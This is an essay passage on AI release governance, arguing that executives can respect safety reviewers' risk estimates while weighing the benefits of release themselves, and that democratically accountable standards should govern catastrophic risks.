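An executive who always deferred to safety staff would be letting them judge a system's benefits as well as its dangers. Safety staff usually know best how likely a system is to fail, but they have no special knowledge of what its users would gain. A parent with a feverish child at three in the morning, for example, may have nobody to ask except the pharmacy's chatbot. If a delay does 25 units of harm rather than 5 because thousands of people like her would go without help, an executive who obeys every warning will do more harm than one who ignores them all.

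Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists larger benefits, including new medicines, stronger infrastructure and progress on old scientific problems. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so he has an interest in stressing them. These benefits come from advanced AI as a whole, so delaying one model by two weeks would sacrifice very little of them. Lehane accepts that safety should come first if a company can't meet its safety standards without slowing down.

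An executive can respect safety staff's expertise and still keep part of the decision. He could accept the reviewer's estimate that a release has a 17 per cent chance of causing harm, unless he has evidence against it, and then decide whether the benefits justify the risk. If he goes ahead, he should write down what losses he thinks a delay would cause and who would bear them. Directors could then see whether he was protecting patients or quarterly sales.

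The division is less clear in practice, because the reviewer also makes value judgements. When she calls a harm "serious", she is deciding how much an insult matters compared with an injury, and she may give little weight to people whose requests a strict filter would block. An executive can reasonably question these judgements even if he knows nothing about testing models.

Neither the executive nor the reviewer has a public mandate to decide how much danger other people should face. Lehane concedes that AI companies largely set their own rules on the most serious risks, and calls for democratically accountable standards, including shared rules for when development should slow or stop. Under such rules, an executive would not be free to decide that his company's benefits outweighed a catastrophic risk to everyone else, and a reviewer would not have to persuade him otherwise.
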